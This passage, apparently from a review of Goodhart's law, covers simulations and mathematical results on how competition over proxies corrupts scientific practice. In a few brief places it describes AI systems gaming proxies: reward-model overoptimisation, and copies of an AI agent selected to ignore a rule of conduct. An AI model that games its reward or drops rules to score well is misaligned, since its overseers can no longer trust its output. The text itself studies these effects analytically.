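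The two formulas differ in how quickly care removes false positives. In the original, each reduction in effort adds many false positives, and the extra papers outweigh the benefit of better hypotheses. In Stewart and Plotkin's version, a little care removes most false positives, so a lab that is already careful gains few papers by relaxing slightly. Which formula is more accurate is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields.

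Stewart and Plotkin agree that replication alone does not preserve good methods. Replication can help when combined with theory, because it widens the range of starting points from which labs evolve towards high effort. It works best as a policy carried out by an outside agency, especially if the literature is small relative to the number of labs, so that each lab has a real chance of being checked. When labs earn rewards for replicating and the replication rate can evolve, high levels of replication can instead return a careful population to minimum effort, much as in the corrected runs of the original model.

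### Funding lotteries and open science

Changing how universities hire is slow because many institutions would have to act together, but journals and funding agencies can move faster. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) asked whether journals and funders could protect good methods while hiring still depended on publication counts. Their model relaxes three assumptions of the original: that negative results are never published, that reviewers never stop a wrong result, and that labs need no money.

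Each lab in this version has a single trait, its false-positive rate, which starts at 5%. Labs begin with ten units of funding and spend one on each study. They must then win grants, which a funder awards one at a time, each to one of ten randomly chosen applicants. The labs with the most papers still pass on their methods.

Giving grants to the applicants with the most publications led to a runaway increase in false findings. A pure lottery slowed the increase, but the eventual result was no better. A lottery removes one advantage of careless labs without giving careful ones any advantage, so nothing counteracts selection at the hiring stage. Always funding the most rigorous applicant worked well when grants were small and labs had to keep applying. When grants were very large, a few early winners could rely on one award for a long time, and methods could deteriorate even under this rule.

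No funder can reliably identify the most rigorous lab, so Smaldino and colleagues also tested less demanding policies. One was a modified lottery, which Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, had proposed for other reasons. They argued that review panels cannot rank good proposals accurately and that bias influences their rankings, so panels should select the most meritorious proposals and draw lots among them. In the simulation, the lottery excluded labs whose false-positive rate was above a threshold. Excluding only those above 30% often reduced the share of false findings by 60% compared with a pure lottery. Giving about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous applicants and distributing the rest at random also helped.

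These figures need some caution. If one hypothesis in ten is true, a lab with a false-positive rate just under 30% still gets about three-quarters of its positive findings wrong, so reductions as large as 60% probably require help from journals and reviewers as well. To keep the model manageable, Smaldino and colleagues also left out the time that careful work takes, and they expect that including it would make the remedies less effective.

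That omission matters most for one popular reform, publishing negative results. In the simulation, this protected good methods only if negative results were about as easy to publish as positive ones, or brought nearly as much prestige. With complete equality, every study yields a paper, so a careless lab gains nothing from false positives. In the original model, however, it would still gain from speed. A lab with minimum effort would complete and publish 1.6 times as many studies as one with an effort of 75, so selection would continue to favour it.

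Similarly, unless funders rewarded rigour, better peer review improved labs' methods only when reviewers caught nearly every error. When journals combined moderate improvements in reviewing and in the publication of negative results, the literature became more accurate, but labs remained careless and journals had to filter out their bad work. Smaldino and colleagues warn that the literature could deteriorate quickly if this filtering failed.

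The filter may also be unreliable because the reviewers come from the same population of researchers. Smaldino and colleagues doubt that people who do careless research would become excellent reviewers, but their model treats review quality as a fixed number. A recent paper on AI research, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), replaces that number with a population of reviewers who also adapt, and identifies conditions under which reviewers' choices reinforce authors' behaviour.

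Other proposals change the selection step. Barnett and colleagues simulated random audits that could close labs with poor methods. The audits stopped such methods from spreading, but Wu and colleagues think the simulation assumes too much about how accurately auditors can measure a lab's false-positive rate and how willing scientists are to shut down their colleagues' labs. In *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (2023), Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues propose rewarding groups of scientists instead of individuals. A researcher who spends a month checking a colleague's analysis publishes fewer papers, but the group may do better work. If hiring and funding depended on the group's success, that kind of help could spread.

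## Simulations that combine choice and selection: Braganza's model

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, laboratories do not care whether their findings are true and never change how they work. The economic models let workers choose how to work, but no worker is replaced by a more successful colleague's student. Most real researchers want to do good science and also have to publish enough to stay employed. Braganza built a simulation to find out what happens when choice and selection act together. People who care about the goal might limit the drift towards the proxy, or competition might remove them before they could make a difference.

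### How the model works

The model usually contains 100 agents, who could stand for researchers, doctors or firms. Each agent has a practice, which Braganza represents as a direction on a flat map with one axis for the proxy and another for the goal. Two angles describe the map:

- **The goal angle γ** separates the two axes. At 0° the proxy is perfect. At 90° work aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm.
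- **The practice angle θ** is the direction of an agent's practice, measured from the proxy axis. An agent with θ = 0° works only for the proxy, and an agent with θ = γ works only for the goal.

An agent who puts in effort *e* produces

proxy output = e cosθ

goal output = e cos(γ − θ)

Most of the runs use a goal angle of 45°. At that angle, an agent who puts ten units of effort purely into the proxy produces ten units of proxy output and contributes 7.1 to the goal. An agent who works purely for the goal contributes ten to the goal and 7.1 to the proxy, and one halfway between produces 9.2 of each. An agent's own angle, θ, summarises everything the agent does, so a researcher who cheats occasionally has a smaller θ than she would otherwise have.

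Effort *e* costs the agent e²/t, where *t* is talent. Talent averages 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and makes work toward both the proxy and the goal easier.

Competition, *c*, is the share of agents who are losing at any moment. At *c* = 0.9, only the top 10% by proxy output are safe. The survival threshold is the proxy output that separates winners from losers, and it rises when everyone works harder.

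An agent's utility, or overall satisfaction, is the value of her standing in the competition, plus *g* times her goal output, minus the cost of her effort. If her proxy output is *x* units above the threshold, her standing is worth x^0.88. If it is *x* units below, her standing is worth −2.25 × x^0.88, so a shortfall lowers her utility by more than twice as much as an equal surplus raises it. Braganza took both numbers from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. The intrinsic incentive *g* is how much she cares about the goal for its own sake. At g = 1, a unit of goal output matters about as much to her as a unit of proxy output above the threshold.

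Every time step has two phases. In the decision phase, the agents take turns in random order. Each one looks at what the others are producing, considers a short list of changes to her effort, and makes the one that gives her the most utility. In the evolution phase, each loser has a 10% chance of being permanently replaced by a newcomer, who copies the practice angle of a randomly chosen winner with a random error of about 2°. Newcomers do not inherit talent, and *g* is the same for everyone.

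### Reaching the threshold or giving up

If the threshold is 7, the formulas imply that an agent of average talent who cares only about the proxy will work just hard enough to clear it. Another unit of output is worth about 2 to her when she is one unit below the threshold, but only about 0.9 when she is one unit above it, which is less than the 1.6 she gives up in extra effort. If the threshold rises to 11, her effort rises with it. At 12 she stops trying to reach it, because doing so would leave her worse off than accepting the loss, and her effort falls back to about 8.5.

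In the simulation, many agents clustered just above the threshold, while others fell well short and saved their energy. When enough agents gave up, the threshold dropped and some of their rivals started trying again. Experimenters have also observed people in contests giving up in this way and splitting into a hard-working group and a resigned one. Braganza says he did not have these patterns in mind when he designed the model. The match supports his account of effort, but it isn't evidence about how practices evolve, because the same patterns appeared when he switched selection off.

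Agents clear the threshold more easily if they are talented or if their practices favour the proxy. To reach a threshold of 8, an agent at θ = 0° needs 8 units of effort, while an agent at 45° needs 11.3, which is twice as burdensome. When competition is weak, goal-oriented agents put in the extra effort and contribute the most to the goal. But they are the first to give up when it is intense, even if they are highly talented. Some losers then contribute more to the goal than many winners, and nobody can identify these losers from proxy scores alone. Braganza concludes that people who regard such a system as a meritocracy and people who regard it as a racket are probably both partly right.

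Screening for talent keeps good people in place but has no cumulative effect, because agents who leave take their talent with them. Practices, however, pass from winners to newcomers, so a small preference for proxy-seeking can accumulate over many generations.

### How much competition is best

In his first runs, Braganza set *g* to zero, so that agents cared only about winning, and ended each run after 100 steps. Average proxy and goal output were both highest at a competition level of about 0.6. With less competition, agents had little reason to work and the system did little to retain talented ones, while with more, too many agents gave up. When he switched selection off, the best level was about 0.7, which suggests that discouragement is the main limit on how much competition is useful.

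Practices drifted toward the proxy even in these short runs. The average practice angle began at 22.5°, halfway between proxy and goal, and fell faster when competition was stronger. Stronger competition speeds up turnover, with about nine agents losing their places at each step when c = 0.9, compared with one when c = 0.1.

The level of competition that best serves the goal depends on the quality of the proxy. With a goal angle of 90°, proxy output still peaked at a competition level near 0.6, but goal performance peaked at a much lower level of competition. An administrator who watched only the proxy would therefore choose too much competition. At larger angles, competing on the proxy could substantially harm the goal.

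When Braganza then gave the agents a moderate intrinsic incentive (g = 1), goal output generally rose. Proxy output also rose when the goal angle was below 90°, because agents who found their work worthwhile did more of it. When the angle was above 90°, the incentive could lower proxy output while raising goal output, so a conscientious workforce would look bad if judged by the proxy.

After 10,000 steps with *g* = 1, the best level of competition was about 0.2. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.6, because both the run length and *g* differed. An earlier version of the paper, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), provides a fairer comparison. With *g* = 1 and 100 steps, goal output stopped improving at a competition level of about 0.4, although proxy output kept rising until about 0.6. A longer run therefore lowers the best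 level, but probably by less than the drop from 0.6 to 0.2.

Agents' average utility was also lower under strong competition, and at *c* = 0.9 it was negative in the short runs. This follows fairly directly from the set-up, because *c* fixes the share of agents who count as losers, and they cannot reduce that share even if they all work harder.

### Where the drift stops

In Smaldino and McElreath's main runs, effort fell to its minimum, whereas in Braganza's long runs with g = 1, practices drifted towards the proxy but settled before reaching it. They settled at about the same angle at every level of competition, and stronger competition only made them settle sooner.

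The practices stop drifting because motivation affects effort. An agent whose practice moves closer to the proxy needs less effort to reach the threshold. But she also contributes less to the goal, which she cares about, so she finds the work less rewarding and does less of it. Beyond a certain point, the loss of motivation outweighs the gain in efficiency, and she becomes more likely to lose her place. The drift stops without a manager intervening and without selection for the goal.

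Braganza calls this resting state lock-in. Every agent in it values the goal and can see that its own work could serve the goal better, but agents whose practices lie closer to the goal tend to lose out. He suggests that standardised tests and the journal impact factor may persist for this reason, despite widespread dissatisfaction with both.

He tested the result in several ways:

- **Changing one setting at a time.** The resting point depended mainly on the goal angle γ and the intrinsic incentive *g*. Competition and the risk of removal affected how quickly practices reached it. The number of agents and the spread of talent mostly affected how much the results varied. More than 100 further runs with other combinations of settings turned up no exceptions.
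- **Starting from an ideal population.** When every agent began by working purely for the goal, practices drifted to the same resting point. They stayed put only if newcomers copied without error, because selection then had no alternatives to choose from.
- **Limiting what agents can see.** In the 2019 version, agents who could observe only 9 or 22 neighbours behaved as before, with more variation.
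- **Simplifying the rewards.** In one variant, every winner gained one unit of utility and every loser lost one, whatever the margin. Agents worked less, but the parameters had the same effects.
- **Changing the selection rule.** In another variant, agents with higher proxy output had more successors and the agents who left were chosen at random. The main results survived. When Braganza also replaced the S-shaped value of winning and losing with a straight line, the split between hard-working and resigned agents disappeared, but practices still settled at a similar distance from full proxy-seeking.

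The most informative variant gave agents practice agency, meaning that they could choose their practice as well as their effort, turning it by up to 5° in either direction at each step. The population settled almost at once, the evolutionary process hardly mattered, and the resting angle was about twice as large. Agents who could choose their practice served the goal better than agents who had inherited it, although both groups cared about the goal equally.

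### Why the resting point lies where it does

A simplified version of the model, not found in Braganza's papers, explains both the resting point and the doubling. It replaces the S-shaped value of winning and losing with a constant reward *m* for each unit of proxy output. (Braganza uses *m* for the size of copying errors.) His test with a straight line suggests that this change does not move the resting point much.

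With a constant reward, each unit of effort gives an agent

m cosθ + g cos(γ − θ)

in satisfaction. Trigonometry turns this sum into a single cosine, A cos(θ − φ), where A = √(m² + g² + 2mg cosγ) and

tanφ = g sinγ / (m + g cosγ).

The angle φ is the direction in which work is most satisfying. It lies between the proxy and the goal, and moves towards the goal as *g* increases relative to *m*.

An agent keeps working until the cost of another unit of effort, 2e/t, equals the satisfaction it brings. Her effort is therefore

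e = (tA/2) cos(θ − φ).

Selection depends on proxy output, which is e cosθ. Substituting for *e* gives

proxy output = (tA/2) cos(θ − φ) cosθ = (tA/4) [cos(2θ − φ) + cosφ].

This is largest when 2θ = φ, so selection favours the practice angle θ = φ/2. An agent who can choose her own practice maximises her utility, which at the best level of effort is (tA²/4) cos²(θ − φ) and is largest at θ = φ. Choice therefore leads to exactly twice the angle that selection does, whatever the values of *m*, *g* and γ. This agrees with the roughly twofold difference in Braganza's simulation.

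If people care equally about the proxy and the goal (*m* = *g*) and the goal angle is 45°, φ is 22.5°. Selection leads to 11.25° and choice to 22.5°. The table shows what an agent of average talent does at four practice angles when *m* and *g* both equal 1. The last column shows her proxy output if her effort were fixed at 9 units.

| Practice angle θ | Effort | Proxy output | Goal output | Utility | Proxy output at fixed effort |
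|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (proxy only) | 8.54 | 8.54 | 6.04 | 7.29 | 9.00 |
| 11.25° (selection) | 9.06 | 8.89 | 7.53 | 8.21 | 8.83 |
| 22.5° (choice) | 9.24 | 8.54 | 8.54 | 8.54 | 8.31 |
| 45° (goal only) | 8.54 | 6.04 | 8.54 | 7.29 | 6.36 |

An agent would be happier and do more for the goal at 22.5° than at 11.25°, but her proxy output would be about 4% lower. This small disadvantage is enough to keep the population locked in because selection acts on it in every generation.

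The force that stops the drift is equally small. Moving from 45° to 11.25° raises an agent's proxy output by 47%, so a goal-oriented population drifts quickly at first. Moving on from 11.25° to 0° lowers it by only 4%. Differences in talent between any two agents matter more than that, and a new shortcut that raised the scores of pure proxy-seekers by 5% would cancel the loss.

The exact angles depend on *m*, which varies in the full model. When g = 1, a unit of proxy output is worth about 0.9 to someone one unit above the threshold and about 2 to someone one unit below it. With these values of *m*, the simplified version gives resting points of about 12° and 7°, respectively.

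The simplified version also limits how far caring about the goal can shift practices through selection alone. However large *g* becomes, φ never exceeds γ, so selection never favours a practice more than halfway from the proxy to the goal, whereas agents who choose their practices can get almost all the way.

### When the brake fails

The last column of the table shows proxy output if everyone works equally hard. It is then proportional to cosθ, which is highest at 0°. An agent who has stopped caring about her work loses nothing in the competition, and selection pushes practices all the way to the proxy, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Caring about the goal protects good practices only if it makes people work harder and the extra work raises their scores.

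Effort may be close to fixed in many real competitions. A junior researcher who already works every evening cannot work much more, even on a project she finds meaningful. Some laboratories already produce as much as their equipment and staff allow, however motivated people are. Even partial limits on effort weaken the brake. In the simplified model, if the cost of effort rose with its cube instead of its square, so that long hours became exhausting sooner, the resting point would fall from 11.25° to about 7.6°. Braganza reported no runs with a different cost function, so his robustness tests do not cover this assumption.

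High stakes have a similar effect. If winning matters ten times as much to people as the goal does, selection moves them to within 2° of full proxy-seeking. They work hard no matter how pointless they find the task, because losing would be so bad for them. This weighting may describe academic hiring better than equal weights do, since the loser often has to leave research.

### Can people inherit their motives?

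Every agent in the simulation, including each newcomer, cares about the goal to the same degree. In reality, supervisors pass on attitudes as well as techniques, and a profession may drive out people who care too much. If *g* could change through copying and selection, competition might gradually weaken the concern for the goal that restrains it.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled a population of copies of an AI agent that inherits this kind of trade-off. Each copy must either complete a task or observe a rule of conduct. In every generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in 20%. A copy that always chooses the task has the best individual chance of success, but a population of such copies dies out the first time the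 environment rewards conduct. The population that grows fastest in the long run divides its copies 80 to 20 between the task and good conduct. If the environment rewards only the task, every copy that observes the rule slows the population's growth, and selection favours copies that always ignore the rule.

This suggests that ranking researchers by publications alone would eventually produce researchers who care only about publications. The result is more mixed in the simplified version of Braganza's model, where a higher *g* makes an agent work harder. This raises her proxy output as long as her practice does at least some good for the goal, and selection would then favour conscientious people. The results differ because an agent in Brennan and colleagues' model must choose between the task and the rule, while a unit of work in Braganza's model can serve both the proxy and the goal.

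The result changes when the proxy is bad enough. If the goal angle is 120° and people care twice as much about the proxy as about the goal, selection leads to a practice angle of 15°, where each unit of effort does about a quarter of a unit of harm. Conscientious people find such work distasteful and do less of it, so selection would favour colleagues who care less. Inherited motives would therefore strengthen the brake when the proxy is reasonably good, but weaken it when the proxy is harmful and the brake is most needed.

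Braganza recognised in 2019 that *g* need not be fixed. He suggested that future models could let people's concern for the goal depend on their neighbours, for instance through moral stories that spread from person to person. The published simulations do not include this.

### Proxies that change

The goal angle is also fixed throughout each run, and winners cannot change the competition's rules, although Braganza's wider theory implies that the angle should move. He argues that winners usually have the most say over what counts as winning. Successful scientists review papers and sit on hiring committees, and they may prefer candidates who work as they do. He compares this to how a peacock's tail and the peahen's taste for large tails can reinforce each other. Established winners also have a reason to defend a proxy after others lose faith in it, because questioning it would devalue their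 own careers.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* shows how much it can matter whether the evaluation adapts. In its model of AI research, authors choose between work designed to get accepted and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgements based on superficial signs of merit. Work designed for acceptance benefits authors more than exploratory work once the share of quick reviews passes a certain level. Quick reviewing becomes more attractive once enough authors produce such work, because submissions pile up and careful checking takes too long.

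Suppose both tipping points are at 50%. If fewer than half the authors write for acceptance and fewer than half the reviews are quick, exploration and careful reviewing sustain each other. If both shares are above half, the community moves towards superficial work and reviewing, and neither group gains by changing alone. If only one share is above half, the outcome depends on the exact starting point and on how quickly each group adapts.

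Lock-in has a stronger meaning here than in Braganza's model. In his model, the population returns to the same resting point from any starting point, so the effects of a temporary reform eventually wear off unless it permanently changes γ or *g*. In the model of authors and reviewers, two communities with identical rules can end up in opposite states because of their histories. A few years of extra support for careful reviewers could produce a lasting recovery if it moved the community past the tipping point, while a smaller reform would have no lasting effect. That model's numbers are illustrative, so it does not establish which description fits real peer review.

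### Missing measurements

Braganza did not fit his model to data from any real competition either. A time step has no particular length, and the average talent of 10 is arbitrary. No one has measured the goal angle of a scientific field, though Braganza expects the angle in social systems to be closer to 90° than to 0° because complicated systems offer more ways to raise a score without doing anything useful. The best competition level of 0.6 therefore does not imply that a university should reject 60% of its applicants. A post with a hundred applicants would correspond roughly to c = 0.99, which is above the highest level he simulated.

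The shape of the trade-off is uncertain too. On Braganza's map, an agent who holds her effort constant can raise her proxy output only by doing less for the goal. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of collaboration and publishing among early-career researchers, points out that people can add papers to their CVs without necessarily lowering the quality of their work. If everyone did so, publication counts and the threshold for getting hired would rise, but research would be no worse. A rise in papers per researcher therefore does not by itself show that practices have drifted as the model describes.

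Braganza claims that the low but steady statistical power of published behavioural studies gives his model some support, because it fits a resting point short of the extreme better than a complete collapse. It does fit better, but power would also stay low and steady if journals enforced weak minimum standards, or if researchers kept doing what their predecessors had done.

### Three remedies

Braganza draws three proposals from the model: improve the proxy, reduce competition, or strengthen people's intrinsic motivation. He considers none of them sufficient alone.

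Improving the proxy by reducing the goal angle was the most reliable way to improve results. Institutions can do this by strengthening peer review and statistical standards, or by penalising known abuses. In the simplified model, with *m* and *g* both equal to 1, narrowing the angle from 90° to 45° triples an average agent's goal output at the resting point that selection produces, from 2.5 to 7.5. But limits of time and money still make every proxy imperfect.

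Reducing competition slows the drift, which gives institutions time to repair the proxy, and it makes agents happier. It may be the best option when the proxy is poor and nobody can improve it. Braganza mentions partial lotteries as one way to do this. In the main model, however, reducing competition does not change where practices finally settle, and too little competition leaves agents with no reason to work. Preliminary runs suggest that competition may affect where practices settle when agents can choose their practice only some of the time.

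Institutions could also reduce the value of winning without changing the number of winners. In the simplified model, this lowers goal output when the goal angle is below 90°, because people work less. It has no effect at 90° and raises goal output only above 90°. The case for smaller rewards is stronger if the burden of people's effort is also counted, as it is in Baker's cosine rule.

Braganza treats intrinsic motivation, *g*, as the product of how much people value the goal and how well they understand the effect of their own work on it. He therefore suggests strengthening it through education and awareness campaigns, and supports calls for more teaching of the humanities. In the simplified model with a goal angle of 90°, doubling *g* doubles goal output.

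Competition makes this remedy harder to apply. The benefits of serving the goal are usually uncertain, distant and spread over strangers, while the rewards for a high score are immediate and personal. People may also pursue a high score out of loyalty to others. A laboratory head who refuses to use a questionable method may lose the grant that pays her staff, and she may reasonably feel that she owes more to them than to future readers of the literature. Braganza suspects that competition could even select for this kind of loyalty.

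Giving people more freedom over their methods may help where stronger motivation does not. Braganza suggested in 2019 that training in good research practice could provide this freedom by enabling people to recognise and reject the bad habits of their field. In the table above, agents who choose their practices contribute 8.5 units to the goal, compared with 7.5 for agents who have the same motives but inherit their practices. The benefit remains when effort is fixed, because an agent who must work a set number of hours still prefers to spend them at the angle φ. However, it depends on everyone caring about the goal to a similar degree. People who care less will choose practices closer to the proxy, and when effort is fixed they will outscore the rest.

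## Mathematical results: when optimising a proxy harms the goal

Several mathematical results do not depend on the details that matter in the simulations, such as who copies whom, how long a run lasts and how much people care about the goal. They apply to anything that searches for a high score, such as a hiring committee, a government department or an algorithm that trains an AI system, whether or not it has competitors. Some treat the gap between proxy and goal as random error, and others attribute it to something the proxy leaves out.

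### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose a committee scores 1,000 candidates, and each score is the candidate's true merit plus an error:

proxy = goal + error

Merit and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then about 4.6 on average. Because merit and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, on average half of the winner's score is merit and half is error. The committee expects the winner's merit to be about 4.6, but on average it is about 2.3, which is still far above the mean.

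The last column of the table shows what the committee would achieve if it could observe merit directly.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's merit | Highest merit in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The larger the pool, the more the committee overestimates the winner. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls this effect the "overfitting tax" on AI systems that generate many candidate experiments and keep the highest-scoring one. But the winner's merit also rises with the size of the pool, so a wider search is still worthwhile if the errors are normally distributed.

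Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the calculation to errors that are related to merit. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. If the committee accepts only candidates who score above a high threshold *m*, their average merit is about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half of *m*, as in the example. It is negative only if a + c is negative, which means the proxy and the goal were negatively correlated from the start. With normal distributions, therefore, a proxy that is useful at first remains useful however hard anyone optimises it.

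The score becomes less informative among the candidates who pass. In the example, the correlation between score and merit is 0.71 in the whole pool but only about 0.25 among the top one in a thousand. The committee can trust its shortlist, but the score gives it little basis for ranking the people on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination the benign Goodhart's law.

### When large errors are common

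Under a normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen. Other distributions have heavier tails, which means that extreme values are less rare.

Suppose the committee's scores are accurate, except that a clerk types a huge number at random once in 10,000 entries. With 100 candidates, this will probably not matter. With a million, about a hundred will have absurd scores. One of them will win, and that person's merit will be average, so the wider search will have made the result worse.

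El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove several results of this kind. In one, merit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. As the committee becomes more selective, average merit rises at first, then drops sharply, and finally returns to the average of the whole pool. During this process, the correlation between score and merit among the selected candidates becomes negative. If the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail, average merit rises to a plateau. If merit and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If merit does, selection makes the proxy more reliable.

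For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a committee should be. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. To select the top 1% safely, the committee would need a correlation of 0.99995. The limit does not apply to normally distributed errors, and in the first example the committee did well choosing one candidate in a thousand with a correlation of only 0.71.

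Selecting on a proxy can do more damage when the worst candidates have the largest errors. For example, a reviewer may slightly overrate a careful study but greatly overrate a fabricated one, since its author can make the results as impressive as they like. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which extreme errors are more common among worse candidates, but checking the average and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem, because the average is zero and the variance is the same at every level of merit. As selection becomes stricter, the average merit of those selected falls without limit.

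Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a similar case in which merit cannot fall below zero and the largest errors come from candidates with almost no merit. Average merit then falls to zero as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. If the probability density of the error falls with the cube of its size, raising the threshold tenfold cuts average merit by a factor of about 100. If it falls with the fifth power, the factor is about 10,000. The rarer large errors are, the more strongly a large error indicates that a candidate has almost no merit. Predicting how a higher threshold affects average merit therefore requires knowing which candidates produce the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

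El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the algorithm has shown. The designers' test underestimates how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differ in how strongly they react to the user's answers, test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest test score, 61,099, scores only 986 on satisfaction, while the most satisfying version scores 56,539. The simulation shows that an ordinary modelling mistake, without random noise, can produce the kind of extreme error that the theorems describe, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer it as evidence about real platforms.

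Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot find out in advance which of these cases they face. To study the proxy's errors, they would have to compare it with the goal, and nobody can write down everything people want from such a system. More data would be of limited help, because the errors that matter most are extreme ones nobody has yet observed. Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default, since the error can grow in any direction the proxy leaves unconstrained. Not knowing the errors is a good reason for caution, but it does not by itself make harm more likely than benefit. Which is more likely depends on how optimisation affects the things the proxy leaves out.

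### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Random error is only one of the reasons why optimising a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law:

- **Regressional.** The proxy differs from the goal by some error, so choosing high scores also means choosing large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in the extreme ones that optimisation reaches.
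- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers as an illustration. Informative answers tend to be long, but a model that learns to write longer answers need not make them any more informative.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with other aims games the proxy, as Hanoi's rat breeders did.

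*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how large the errors tend to be can discount high scores accordingly. The committee in the first example could halve every score, which would correct its expectations, but the same candidate would still win. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since data from ordinary cases may not show that the relationship will change.

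### Leaving features out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a proxy that is incomplete but has no random error. A person wants more of each of several features of the world. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. The person asks a robot to maximise a score that depends on only some of the features.

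Their first theorem is that if the robot's search settles at a final state, every feature missing from the score is at its lowest level there. If some of an omitted feature remained, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that counts towards the score. That would raise the score, so the search would not have ended there. The same logic applies to the contractor who gives up attention to detail once he can earn a bonus for speed.

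In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a platform cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even balance gives 5 of each and a total value of 20. If the platform optimises only revenue and engagement, and the other two amounts cannot fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, none of the other two, and a total value of about 14.1. In their simulation, total value rose at first and then fell quickly, whichever two features the proxy included.

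The theorem assumes that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for the others. This is reasonable for a teacher's hours or a company's budget, but it fails if an omitted feature supports a measured one. For example, if a laboratory publishes fewer papers when it neglects its staff's health, trying to publish more would lead it to protect their health up to a point.

### A worked example

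The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the theorem with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The value of a state is x + y, and neither feature can be negative. The resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the last. The best state has about 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

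Suppose the world starts at (3, 3). The table shows an optimiser that leaves beauty unchanged until resources run out, then reduces it to free resources for more happiness.

| Happiness (proxy) | Beauty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The end point is worth 1.75 less than the start. The optimiser does no net harm up to a score of 4, and the entire loss comes from the last quarter of a unit. If the world had started at (2, 2), with a value of 4, the same end point would have been a slight improvement.

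### What makes the end point bad

Driving omitted features to their minimum is not always harmful. In another of Neth's examples, two features require the same resources, but one is worth twice as much. An optimiser that maximises only the more valuable feature reaches the best possible state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore needed a further condition, which Neth calls Compactness, to prove that optimisation does harm. Roughly, it means that trading one feature for another indefinitely will eventually push the value below any given level. (Formally, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least a given value must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' lowest levels.) They prove that if this condition holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will push the value as low as one likes. In the example above, if beauty could fall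 to −10 instead of stopping at 0, the search would end at a value of about −5.7.

Neth objects that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because, under the theorem, harm follows only if an omitted feature can fall far enough, and the condition does not guarantee this. The example that starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness, but the lower limit on beauty prevents any net loss. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit, even though an optimiser can still make things much worse without going below that limit.

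He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every state with the highest achievable value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** At least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, the state with the highest score is not the best achievable state. If Actual Balance holds, the highest-scoring state is also worse than the starting state. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, because the best state contains some beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the value is at most 4.25 after all beauty is removed, compared with 6 at the start. It fails at (2, 2), where the starting value is only 4.

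Neth's conditions are easier to apply than Compactness because they require only comparisons between states. Most researchers would say, for example, that their department's research would be worse than it is now if its papers had no significance, however many it published. But Actual Balance assumes much of what one would want to prove, namely that losing an omitted feature would outweigh any gain in the score. The condition is most plausible where things are already going fairly well. In a failing school or a very poor country, optimising even a crude proxy may improve on the present.

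He also suggests a way to decide whether a better measure is worth its cost. In the example, the best state is worth about 2.4 more than the one the proxy leads to, so measuring and optimising the true value is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

### Agents that partly care about the goal

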